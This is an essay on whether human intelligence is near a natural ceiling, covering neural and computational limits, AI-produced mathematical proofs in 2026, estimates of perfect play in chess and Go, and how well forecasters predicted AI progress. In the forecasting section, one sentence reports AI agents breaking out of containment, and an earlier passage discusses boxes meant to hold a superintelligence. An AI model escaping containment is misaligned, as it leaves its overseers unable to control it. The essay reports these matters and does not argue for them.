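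A brain built from neurons may be close to its own limit. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes the physical problems that further evolution would face. Neurons send signals along fibres called axons, using tiny valves that heat can open by accident. A thick axon has enough valves for these accidents to cancel out, but the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy when they narrow to 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already send about six false signals a second. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling the width doubles the energy use and increases speed by only about 40 per cent. Larger brains need longer connections, which cause delays.

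This is the best physical evidence that humans are near a maximum, but that maximum applies only to brains that are made of neurons, fit inside a skull and run on food. Even for such brains, Laughlin expects diminishing returns rather than a fixed limit. Engineers face a similar trade-off, since a single stray atom can make a very small transistor malfunction, but unlike evolution, they can discard the design and start again.

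### A year of thought in nine hours

Suppose a machine thinks exactly as a capable person does, but a thousand times faster, which is a tiny fraction of the ten-million-fold difference in speed between its parts and the brain's. It would do a year of thinking in under nine hours. If its operators left at six in the evening and came back at nine the next morning, it would have had more than 20 months to think unsupervised.

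Many copies working at once can produce a similar effect. In 2026 OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, in 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The agents proved that a fluid that starts smooth and at rest can develop a singularity, where the equations for its motion break down. Together they worked for 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took a further 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

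A century of work divided among many copies of one system is not equivalent to a century of thought by one mathematician, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones and the copies tend to share blind spots. Faster thinking also doesn't guarantee better understanding. A squirrel that thought a million times faster would still not understand marketing, and a person with a mistaken theory can spend extra centuries elaborating it. Experiments would still take time, too. For a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human, waiting a day for cells to grow would be like a human waiting almost three years.

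Speed improves results mainly where good answers are easy to recognise. Someone looking for a proof can try a million ideas and keep the one that works, so a fast mind with ordinary ideas can produce extraordinary proofs. Someone planning a country's education policy can also write a million drafts, but nobody will know for 20 years which was best. A fast machine should therefore pull ahead of humans first in mathematics, programming and games, and we should be careful about inferring from its success there that it is equally far ahead in politics.

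### Limits that bind every mind

Some limits apply to any mind, and people can calculate where a few of them lie, which partly answers the ceiling claim. But these limits are reassuring only if they would stop a machine at a level where humans could still compete with it.

Physics limits how much computing a machine can do with a given amount of energy, but the limit is too high to protect people from a machine more intelligent than they are. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so 20 watts, the power of a brain, is enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If all of a brain's 10^15 synapses passed 100 signals a second, far more than they normally do, the total would be 10^17 signals a second. If each signal does the work of one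 erasure, the physical limit is about 70,000 times higher than the brain's performance. If each does the work of a thousand, the limit is still 70 times higher. The comparison is rough, but it also assumes that the machine uses only 20 watts, and a real machine could use more.

Problems that require exponentially more work as they grow are a more serious obstacle. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) describes a standard example, in which the task is to set a row of switches so that every rule on a list is satisfied. Each rule gives a position for each of three switches, and it is satisfied if at least one of them is in that position. Ten switches have about a thousand possible settings, and a few hundred have more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the only method is to try every setting, each extra switch doubles the work, so a machine a thousand times faster can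 handle only ten more switches in the same time, and one ten million times faster can handle 23 more.

Adams uses problems like this one to argue against fears of superintelligence. He argues that no mind can manipulate information as freely as those fears assume, because it would meet hard problems everywhere, and that people could even use such problems to build boxes that no intelligence could escape. The argument is strong in cryptography. If an attacker can only guess a key, a defender can cancel out a thousandfold increase in the attacker's speed by making the key ten bits longer.

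This argument is incomplete because mathematicians have not proved most of these limits, and an important one has just been disproved. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that no method can solve every switch puzzle without the number of steps growing exponentially. Computer scientists relied on it for nearly 30 years. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. The larger question of P versus NP remains open.

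OpenAI's new method has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of the method's two versions just tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and rules, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle. The episode is a reason to be less confident in unproved limits, but it also shows that removing a limit in theory may give a machine no new power.

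The other gap would remain even if every conjectured limit held. Hardness results usually concern the worst cases, which a machine can often avoid. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a hard problem, but delivery firms manage with routes that are nearly the shortest. Someone who wants to read an encrypted message can try to steal the password instead of breaking the encryption. Exponential growth in the computation required can protect particular things, such as a well-made code, but it does not keep a machine's planning or persuasion close to human level.

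Chaotic systems limit foresight because a small error in measuring their present state grows until it ruins the forecast. If the error doubles every d days, starts at size δ and makes the forecast useless at size Δ, the forecast lasts for d · log₂(Δ/δ) days. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend it by only about 20 days, and measurements a million times more precise extend it by about 40. Very small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones, so the real gain would be smaller, and no mind will be able to predict whether it will rain on a particular day a year from now.

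This limit rules out any plan that depends on predicting a crowd or a market exactly, years in advance, but few successful plans need such predictions. Engineers can build a dam without knowing next month's rainfall, because they design it for the range of likely rain and open the gates when the water rises. Similarly, a machine could do well in a world it couldn't predict if it noticed changes sooner than its opponents and adjusted its plans more quickly.

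### The AI proofs of 2026

The mathematical results of 2026, which include OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, allow a limited test of these arguments. Physicists use theories of this type to describe the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that a quantum version made mathematical sense in four dimensions. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, who withheld it from the public while they checked it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, so the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee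 also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can go wrong. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that does not exclude zero is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this version as a valid statement but reject any attempt to prove it. Among about 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October, the code for around 38 does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

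Computer checking therefore reduces the work people have to do but does not eliminate it. The start-up Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the formal version has 43.1 million lines of Lean, which would take four years to read at a line a second for eight hours a day. The crucial definitions, which determine what the theorem means, take up only about 5,600 lines, according to a Xena post, but its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

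In Boudry and colleagues' terms, these results give people representational access well before imaginative understanding. 许 reports that Impagliazzo called the first version of OpenAI's refutation of his own hypothesis "completely unreadable". OpenAI brought in an outside team, including Impagliazzo and Paturi, that produced a clearer version before publication. The team now plans a fully readable proof and meetings to review it. The Yang–Mills committee is planning meetings for the same purpose.

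The annual Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) has responded with new rules. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. For the 2027 meeting, each author may submit at most five papers. Every paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which a human author explains the work, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allows reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. The public list for 2027 shows 1,665.

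Optimists about human understanding can point out that, as Cook notes, a simpler refutation of the exponential time hypothesis appeared within a month of the first. People could barely read the first one, but that difficulty was temporary rather than a permanent limit on what they could understand. Each of these proofs also answers a question that humans asked, in a formal language that humans designed. None of them is evidence of a truth that humans could never grasp, so DragonGod's doubt still stands.

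But the proofs are strong evidence against the idea that human performance is close to the maximum. The exponential time hypothesis had been unresolved for 27 years. No specialist had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000, but OpenAI's agents solved it in 88 hours.

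## Chess and Go as tests of human estimates of the ceiling

If humans cannot judge how high intelligence can go, they should have trouble judging the limits of skill even in a small, closed domain. Chess and Go are good tests because each has a perfect strategy, which sets a ceiling on how well it can be played. Machines also play both games far better than any person, so people have real examples of play above their own level.

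### What a rating gap means

In the Elo system a win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If the opponent's rating is higher by d, the weaker player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

The weaker player's expected score is ½ when the ratings are equal and 1/11, or about 9 per cent, when the gap is 400 points. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds in the stronger player's favour by ten.

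Magnus Carlsen reached 2882, the highest rating of any human. Stockfish 17, one of the strongest chess programs, is rated somewhere in the 3600s. If we assume 3650, the gap is 768 points and Carlsen's expected score is about 1.2 per cent. In 100 games he would score a little over one point, probably from two or three draws.

This is only a rough figure, because Carlsen earned his rating against humans, Stockfish earned its rating against other programs, and few serious games connect the two groups. Regan and Haworth (2011) point out in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* that the formula uses only the differences between ratings, so the numbers have "no absolute meaning". Adding 500 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged.

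### Perfect chess in the 3800s

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess statistics, has an argument that bounds the ceiling without describing perfect play. It appears in the University at Buffalo seminar notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). Regan calls a player "top-class" if it can expect to score at least 25 per cent against every possible opponent. He thinks it plausible that the best programs already qualify on ordinary hardware, if they have two hours per game plus 30 seconds a move and vary their play a little at random. Without this randomness, an opponent who knew exactly how a program would reply could steer it into a position where it makes a mistake, in every game.

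Putting 25 per cent into the formula gives the largest possible gap:

0.25 = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400))
10^(d/400) = 3
d = 400 × log₁₀(3) ≈ 191

If Stockfish is top-class, no player, however intelligent, could do better against it than a 191-point rating advantage would predict. Adding 191 to 3650 gives 3841. Regan rounds the gap up to 200 points, puts perfect play no higher than the 3800s, and treats 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range.

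Nobody can test the 25 per cent directly, because no perfect opponent is available. But the assumption has a simple meaning. If a program never beats a perfect player, all its points come from draws, so a score of 25 per cent means drawing half the games. The ceiling moves as follows if the program does worse than that:

| Games drawn against a perfect player | Program's score | Gap in Elo points | Rating of perfect play |
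|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 25% | 191 | 3841 |
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 512 | 4162 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 920 | 4570 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 1,320 | 4970 |

Because the gap depends on a logarithm, even a huge error in the estimated number of draws raises the ceiling by only about 1,100 points. Some draws are likely, because most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If they are right, a program that makes no decisive mistake in a game will at least draw it against any opponent.

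A person could learn little about the ceiling from their own games. Against a perfect player rated 3841, Carlsen would score about 0.4 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent against Stockfish. In a 100-game match, that is roughly one draw instead of two or three, too small a difference to tell the opponents apart. People know about the upper part of the scale because programs of different strengths play thousands of games against each other. The claim that humans cannot judge the ceiling is therefore close to true for someone relying on their own games, but much less true for people who can compare programs this way.

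### Why other estimates are higher

Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, puts the limit of chess ratings at about 4000. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026), he reasons that a sufficiently strong player can always force a draw, so nobody can gain a higher rating by beating it. This is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but the figure of 4000 is his own estimate and doesn't follow from the argument. A reader replied with a calculation from around 2010. Programs drew more of their games as their ratings rose and as they had more time to calculate, and extending that trend gave a limit of about 3800, or perhaps 3700.

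Jeremy Rutman also extended a trend in draw rates and got a very different answer. He fitted a straight line to results from humans and programs, and the line reaches 100 per cent draws at a rating of about 5237. Players below that level would still sometimes beat each other, so perfect play would have to be rated at least that high. If it were rated exactly 5237, a program at 3650 would draw only about one game in 4,600 against it. That is possible, but a straight line is a poor guide because a draw rate can approach 100 per cent along a curve, and it depends heavily on the openings and time limits of the games in the data.

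Looser limits come from very weak players. If chess is a draw, at least one move always keeps the draw. A player who picks legal moves at random, with about 35 to choose from on each of 40 moves, therefore draws against perfect play with a probability of at least (1/35)^40. Counting each draw as half a point, the rating formula gives a gap of at most about 24,800 points, so perfect play has a rating below roughly 25,000. A player who picks at random from three sensible moves each time gives a tighter limit. Carlsen is surely better than that player, so perfect play is at most about 7,750 points above him, or about 10,600. If games last 64 moves, that limit rises to about 15,200.

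These figures don't contradict an estimate in the 3800s. They are deliberately far too high, because they are calculated as if only one move in each position held the draw, when usually many do. But they show that someone without a chess program could prove that the ceiling is finite and calculate an upper bound for it.

Another method uses how far ahead a program looks. Ferreira had the program Houdini play 24,000 games against itself at different depths, and each additional half-move of search was worth about 66 rating points against its deepest version. Continuing that gain to a depth of 80 half-moves, by which most games are over, gives a rating of about 6900. This estimate assumes that the gain stays constant, but looking further ahead can add very little once a program finds a drawing move almost every time.

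Regan's own extrapolations also disagree. He and Haworth developed a way to rate players by the quality of their moves, as judged by a chess program. Stronger players choose the program's favourite move more often, and they give up less advantage when they choose another. Extending the first trend to a player who always agrees with the program gives a rating above 5000. But strong programs agree with each other only about 75 per cent of the time, and a player who agreed with the program that often would fall within the range Regan considers reasonable. Extending the second trend to a player who never gives up any advantage produces a rating of 3193 for one set of games, which is lower than the ratings programs already have. Fast online games give more than 4600, or perhaps 3800 after a correction for the speed of play and the website's generous ratings.

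The program that judged all these moves played at a strength of only about 3100 to 3200. It could not reliably recognise a mistake by a player stronger than itself, so its estimates above that level were noise. The University at Buffalo notes recommend taking such estimates "with chunks not just grains of salt". The 25 per cent argument avoids this problem because it relies on who won, which anyone can see without the great skill needed to judge which of two moves is better.

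### There is more than one perfect player

Even with unlimited computing power, nobody could state a single rating for perfect chess. Suppose a player never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, but otherwise chooses moves at random. In a drawn position, it might make a pointless pawn move that keeps the draw. Top programs would have little trouble drawing with it, so its rating in a tournament among them would be only slightly above theirs. Another player that was equally free of mistakes, but also chose the positions its opponent found hardest, would win far more games and have a much higher rating, although both players are perfect.

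Existing chess programs show that results depend on the opponent. A version of Leela that starts without its queen still beats most humans, including some who could easily beat Stockfish if it also started without its queen. Yet Stockfish is stronger than Leela in ordinary games. Elo gives each player a single number, so it cannot represent one program being better at beating humans and another being better at beating programs. Regan's bound limits how far any player can outscore Stockfish, but a perfect player might still do better against other opponents than its rating predicts.

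### Three stones from God

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and begins with two or more stones already on the board. The number of stones needed to make the game even is another measure of the gap between the players.

Long before programs played Go well, players told a story about a top professional who said how many handicap stones he would need against a perfect player. In *Human level far below the optimum*, a Go forum discussion, a member called hyperpape remembered the remark as something like "I can play God on three stones". Another member thought that Otake Hideo, a leading Japanese professional, had "allegedly" said it. In some tellings the number is four. This is hearsay, and it tells us little about what professionals in general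 believed. The estimate is still worth checking because whoever made it had never played anyone much stronger than the best humans.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, with a two-stone handicap in his favor. He resigned the first game after 245 moves, as *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reports. He won the second by 4.5 points, becoming the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). Two days later he won the third by 11.5 points and took the match.

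The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game plus a 30-second countdown, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not think during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says the organisers chose these conditions to make the chances roughly equal. Most people in the Go world still expected KataGo to win, and thought a single win for Shin would be a success. KataGo had previously dominated professionals who had a two-stone head start, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports from the Korean press. Lee Se-dol, who lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016, recalls in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* that he also lost to AI with a two-stone head start.

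The scores allow a rough measurement in points. Shin began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), and finished it 11.5 ahead, so KataGo won back 7 points. In the second game it won back about 14. Either gain would have beaten him in an even game. The measurement is rough because players with a large lead often give up a few points to keep the position simple, as Shin deliberately did. In the second game he chose a long, well-known opening sequence that settled much of the board before KataGo could complicate it. In the third he avoided fighting for most of the game.

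Three games is also a very small sample. If Shin's chance of winning each game had been only 30 per cent, he would still have had about a one in five chance of winning at least two. The match makes it likely that two stones is near the right handicap for him under those conditions, but we can't rule out that he needs somewhat more.

Shin would presumably need more than two stones against a perfect player, which would be stronger than KataGo. If perfect play is one or two stones better than KataGo, then "three or four" stones is right for the best human alive today. Professionals of Otake's generation may have needed more, since they were probably weaker than Shin, who has trained with strong programs. The estimate could be a stone or two too low, but the match doesn't show that it was foolish.

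The gap between KataGo and perfect play is hard to measure on a full board. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) measures it in endgame puzzles where the board divides into separate regions, so that a solver can calculate the exact score and the best moves to compare with KataGo's play. No solver can do this for the opening or the middle of a game, where players have many more chances to make mistakes.

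Ratings could give a misleading impression of how far a player is from perfect play. Another member of the forum observed that a Go player might be more than 1,000 Elo points below perfect play and still be too strong for a perfect player to give even one stone. If a player's mistakes cost three points per game, a perfect opponent would win nearly every even game by about three points. The rating gap would be enormous, but a four-point head start would reverse the result. Chess players can make many small mistakes and still draw, whereas the usual scoring in Go includes a half-point that rules out draws. Whether humans are close to the ceiling in Go therefore depends on whether we count games or points, and the old estimate in stones was about points.

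Go professionals had a reasonable basis for estimating how far they were from perfect play. They review their games, find moves that lost points, and know roughly what an extra stone is worth. Someone who regularly finds 30 points' worth of mistakes in a game knows that perfect play must be better by at least about that much. This method tends to put the ceiling too low because some mistakes go unrecognised, but it can be useful without a superhuman opponent for comparison.

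### Superhuman programs with blind spots

In February 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness, as Choi reports in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*. A good professional would have beaten Pelrine easily but lost to KataGo. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* incorrectly described Shin, who won three years after Pelrine, as the first human to defeat KataGo, though Pelrine's games were not official.

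By the Elo formula, 14 wins in 15 games would put Pelrine about 460 points above KataGo and therefore far above every human champion, which is absurd. KataGo earned its rating against opponents who weren't looking for that weakness. It had overwhelming results against ordinary opponents but scored only 7 per cent against Pelrine, so it would have failed Regan's test. Chess programs might have similar weaknesses, so results against ordinary rivals cannot establish that Stockfish could score 25 per cent against anyone.

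KataGo's developers have since trained it on positions of the kind that defeated it. Researchers tested several defences in 2024 and found that newly trained attacks could still get past each of them. According to an interviewee in Lantz's *go lives*, the program also still makes real mistakes, mostly in very complicated fights over whether a group of stones will survive. Developers are keen to use such positions for further training. It is unclear whether an amateur could repeat Pelrine's result against the version that Shin played, but that version may well still have blind spots. Shin won differently, by keeping a head start and avoiding the kind of fight in which KataGo is strongest.

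An exploitable weakness proves that a program is below the ceiling, since nobody can repeatedly beat a perfect player in an even match. But it does not show that the program is close to human level in general, because the program is still just as strong against anyone who does not know about the weakness.

### What carries over from games

Chess and Go are evidence against the strict version of the ceiling claim. People have shown that chess has a ceiling, derived upper limits that hold under weak assumptions, and given good reasons to think that the best programs are already close to the ceiling. In Go, a human estimate made without a superhuman opponent still looks reasonable. The estimates are imprecise and sometimes thousands of points apart, but we can trace the disagreements to assumptions about draws, search depth or the choice of opponents.

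Regan's argument works because a chess player cannot invent a new kind of move, everyone agrees on the score, and two players can play each other as many times as necessary. These conditions usually fail outside games. A company in a dispute can go to court, buy its rival or campaign for a new law, and nobody can list all its options in advance. People may disagree for years about who won, and they cannot rerun the dispute a thousand times to see how often each side wins. Without a fixed contest and a score, "25 per cent against every possible opponent" has no clear meaning, so nobody can derive a ceiling from it.

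Some kinds of work are more like games. A program that solves all 500 problems in a programming test has reached the highest possible score, but not the limit of programming ability. The test is too easy to measure the program any further.

Results from handicap games are even harder to apply outside the game. Shin knew before his first move how many points he was ahead, and he could judge throughout the game how much of that lead he could lose and still win. People dealing with a more capable machine would also begin with advantages, such as owning the computers it runs on, but they have no comparable way to work out how large an advantage they would need.

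## How well people have predicted the limits of AI

Many people have predicted what AI systems would be able to do by particular dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened. Such comparisons are possible outside games, where nobody can calculate a limit on ability from draws or handicap stones.

### A tournament in 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for probabilities on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in those fields, and others were superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament.

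By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them were about how well AI systems would do on tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
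|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters greatly underestimated the speed of progress, and this one mistake affected every answer. The four results were linked, because rapid progress in language models would make all of them likely at once. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. Even with the link, those figures imply a chance no higher than the 2.3 per cent they gave the gold medal alone.

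The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions, so the experts' better results on AI may partly reflect general optimism about technology.

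Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Predicting no change would have failed on the AI tests.

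The most accurate forecasters did not agree about the long-term risks of AI, so their accuracy does not show other people whom to trust on those risks. The correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about risks up to 2100 was close to zero. In 2030, the institute will check another forecast: whether Nick Bostrom has declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent.

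### Dates that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software now helps read many scans, but hospitals in 2026 still employ and train radiologists. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Other companies' driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities in 2026, but people still drive nearly all the world's cars.

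In both cases, forecasters treated a job like a test. A radiologist reads scans, but also talks to other doctors, carries out procedures and takes responsibility for mistakes. A driverless car has to cope with rare events, and one error can kill somebody. An Olympiad problem comes with all the information needed to solve it, and a wrong answer harms nobody. In these examples, forecasters expected too little of AI on tests and too much of it in jobs that involve physical danger or legal responsibility. This pattern is plausible, but a handful of cases can't establish it, especially since people remember the most embarrassing predictions best.

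The same person can also guess both too early and too late on one question. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch scored his own forecasts of when the Unique Games Conjecture would be proved. The conjecture is a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was too early. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, and he was right. In January 2026 he thought a proof was still 10 to 20 years away, but it came seven months later.

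Forecasts of AGI have moved in both directions too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* tracks individual forecasters with good records. They tended to bring their dates forward in 2023 and 2024 and push them back in 2025. Everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 brought it forward. Forecasters could correct a consistent bias by moving all their dates in the other direction, but several who moved their dates back in 2025 reversed the change within months.

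For tests of reasoning since 2022, though, forecasters clearly tended to expect too little of AI. Unwritten expectations are worse evidence, because people adjust them afterwards. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that 20 years earlier, sceptical computer scientists, himself included, would have said they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved Millennium Problems. He complains that when both things had happened, many people denied ever having doubted them and named some new achievement to wait for.

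### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of a survey about AGI, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts put a 25 per cent chance on 2039 or earlier and a 25 per cent chance on a date after 2065.

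These are predictions about what other panellists will agree on, which may lag behind what AI can do. Questions of this kind are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised one of its early reports after a reader pointed out such an error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

One of the panel's short-term forecasts, for METR's 80 per cent time horizon, already looks too cautious. This horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes 80 per cent of the time. The longest horizon for any system was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so about five-sixths of the expected rise had happened in 18 days.

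People who build AI expect much more from it than the public does. In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. More than half the staff, but only 5 per cent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then.

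Anthropic's staff and the Americans surveyed gave similar answers about what AI can do today, but they disagreed about how fast it will improve and how much time it saves. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26 per cent told Sacher and colleagues that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59 per cent of the staff. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* also used each person's answers to calculate American economic growth in 2030, and beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap between the two groups' results. Anthropic's staff may know more, because they work with the newest models every day. But they also chose to join an AI company, profit if it succeeds, and do the kind of work that AI is best at. In the 2022 tournament, experts were less wrong than superforecasters about AI, which is some reason to trust insiders on the subject, but experts on climate technology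 were more wrong than superforecasters.

### Whether a proof about P versus NP is near

Someone at a dinner on 19 November 2026 asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. He woke the next morning to news of a proof (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

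Specialists now disagree about the largest question left, P versus NP, which is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Gasarch. A computer can check a proposed group almost instantly by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying every possible one. Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P and NP are different. To prove it, someone would have to show that every fast method fails, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

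Aaronson became optimistic because AI systems had started to prove results of this type. The time needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows roughly as n^ω. The method taught in schools gives an ω of 3, a faster one from the 1960s gives about 2.81, and many experts were confident that the true value was 2. In November OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4, so no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected proving any value above 2 to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ. He now feels "in [his] bones" that a proof that they differ is not far off.

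In the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI both settled a problem that researchers had considered a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. The problem compares the determinant and the permanent of a table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have longer formulas of the same kind. A computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the new proofs rule out any comparably short calculation of the permanent that uses only addition and multiplication. P versus NP concerns every kind of calculation, so the proofs do not settle it. For a table with n rows and n columns, they show only that the work grows faster than any fixed power of n, while the best known method takes about 2^n steps.

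Eight days after Aaronson's post, Fortnow predicted the opposite on the Computational Complexity blog, writing that no human or machine will find a proof settling whether P equals NP in his lifetime. He argues that nobody has a good approach to the problem and that people barely understand computation, since they cannot even explain why neural networks work as well as they do. He compares giving the problem to language models to sending a large team of cavemen to the moon. Some of the obstacles are theorems. Suppose every computer could consult a device that instantly answers certain questions. Whether P equals NP would then depend on the device, so a proof that works equally well for every device cannot settle the question. This rules out many of the standard techniques.

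A reader named Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in months or days, so Fortnow would need to be confident that human mathematicians could not have solved the problem in hundreds of years either. Patrick added that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, must once have looked just as hopeless, because a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. Mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques that did not exist when Kepler proposed it.

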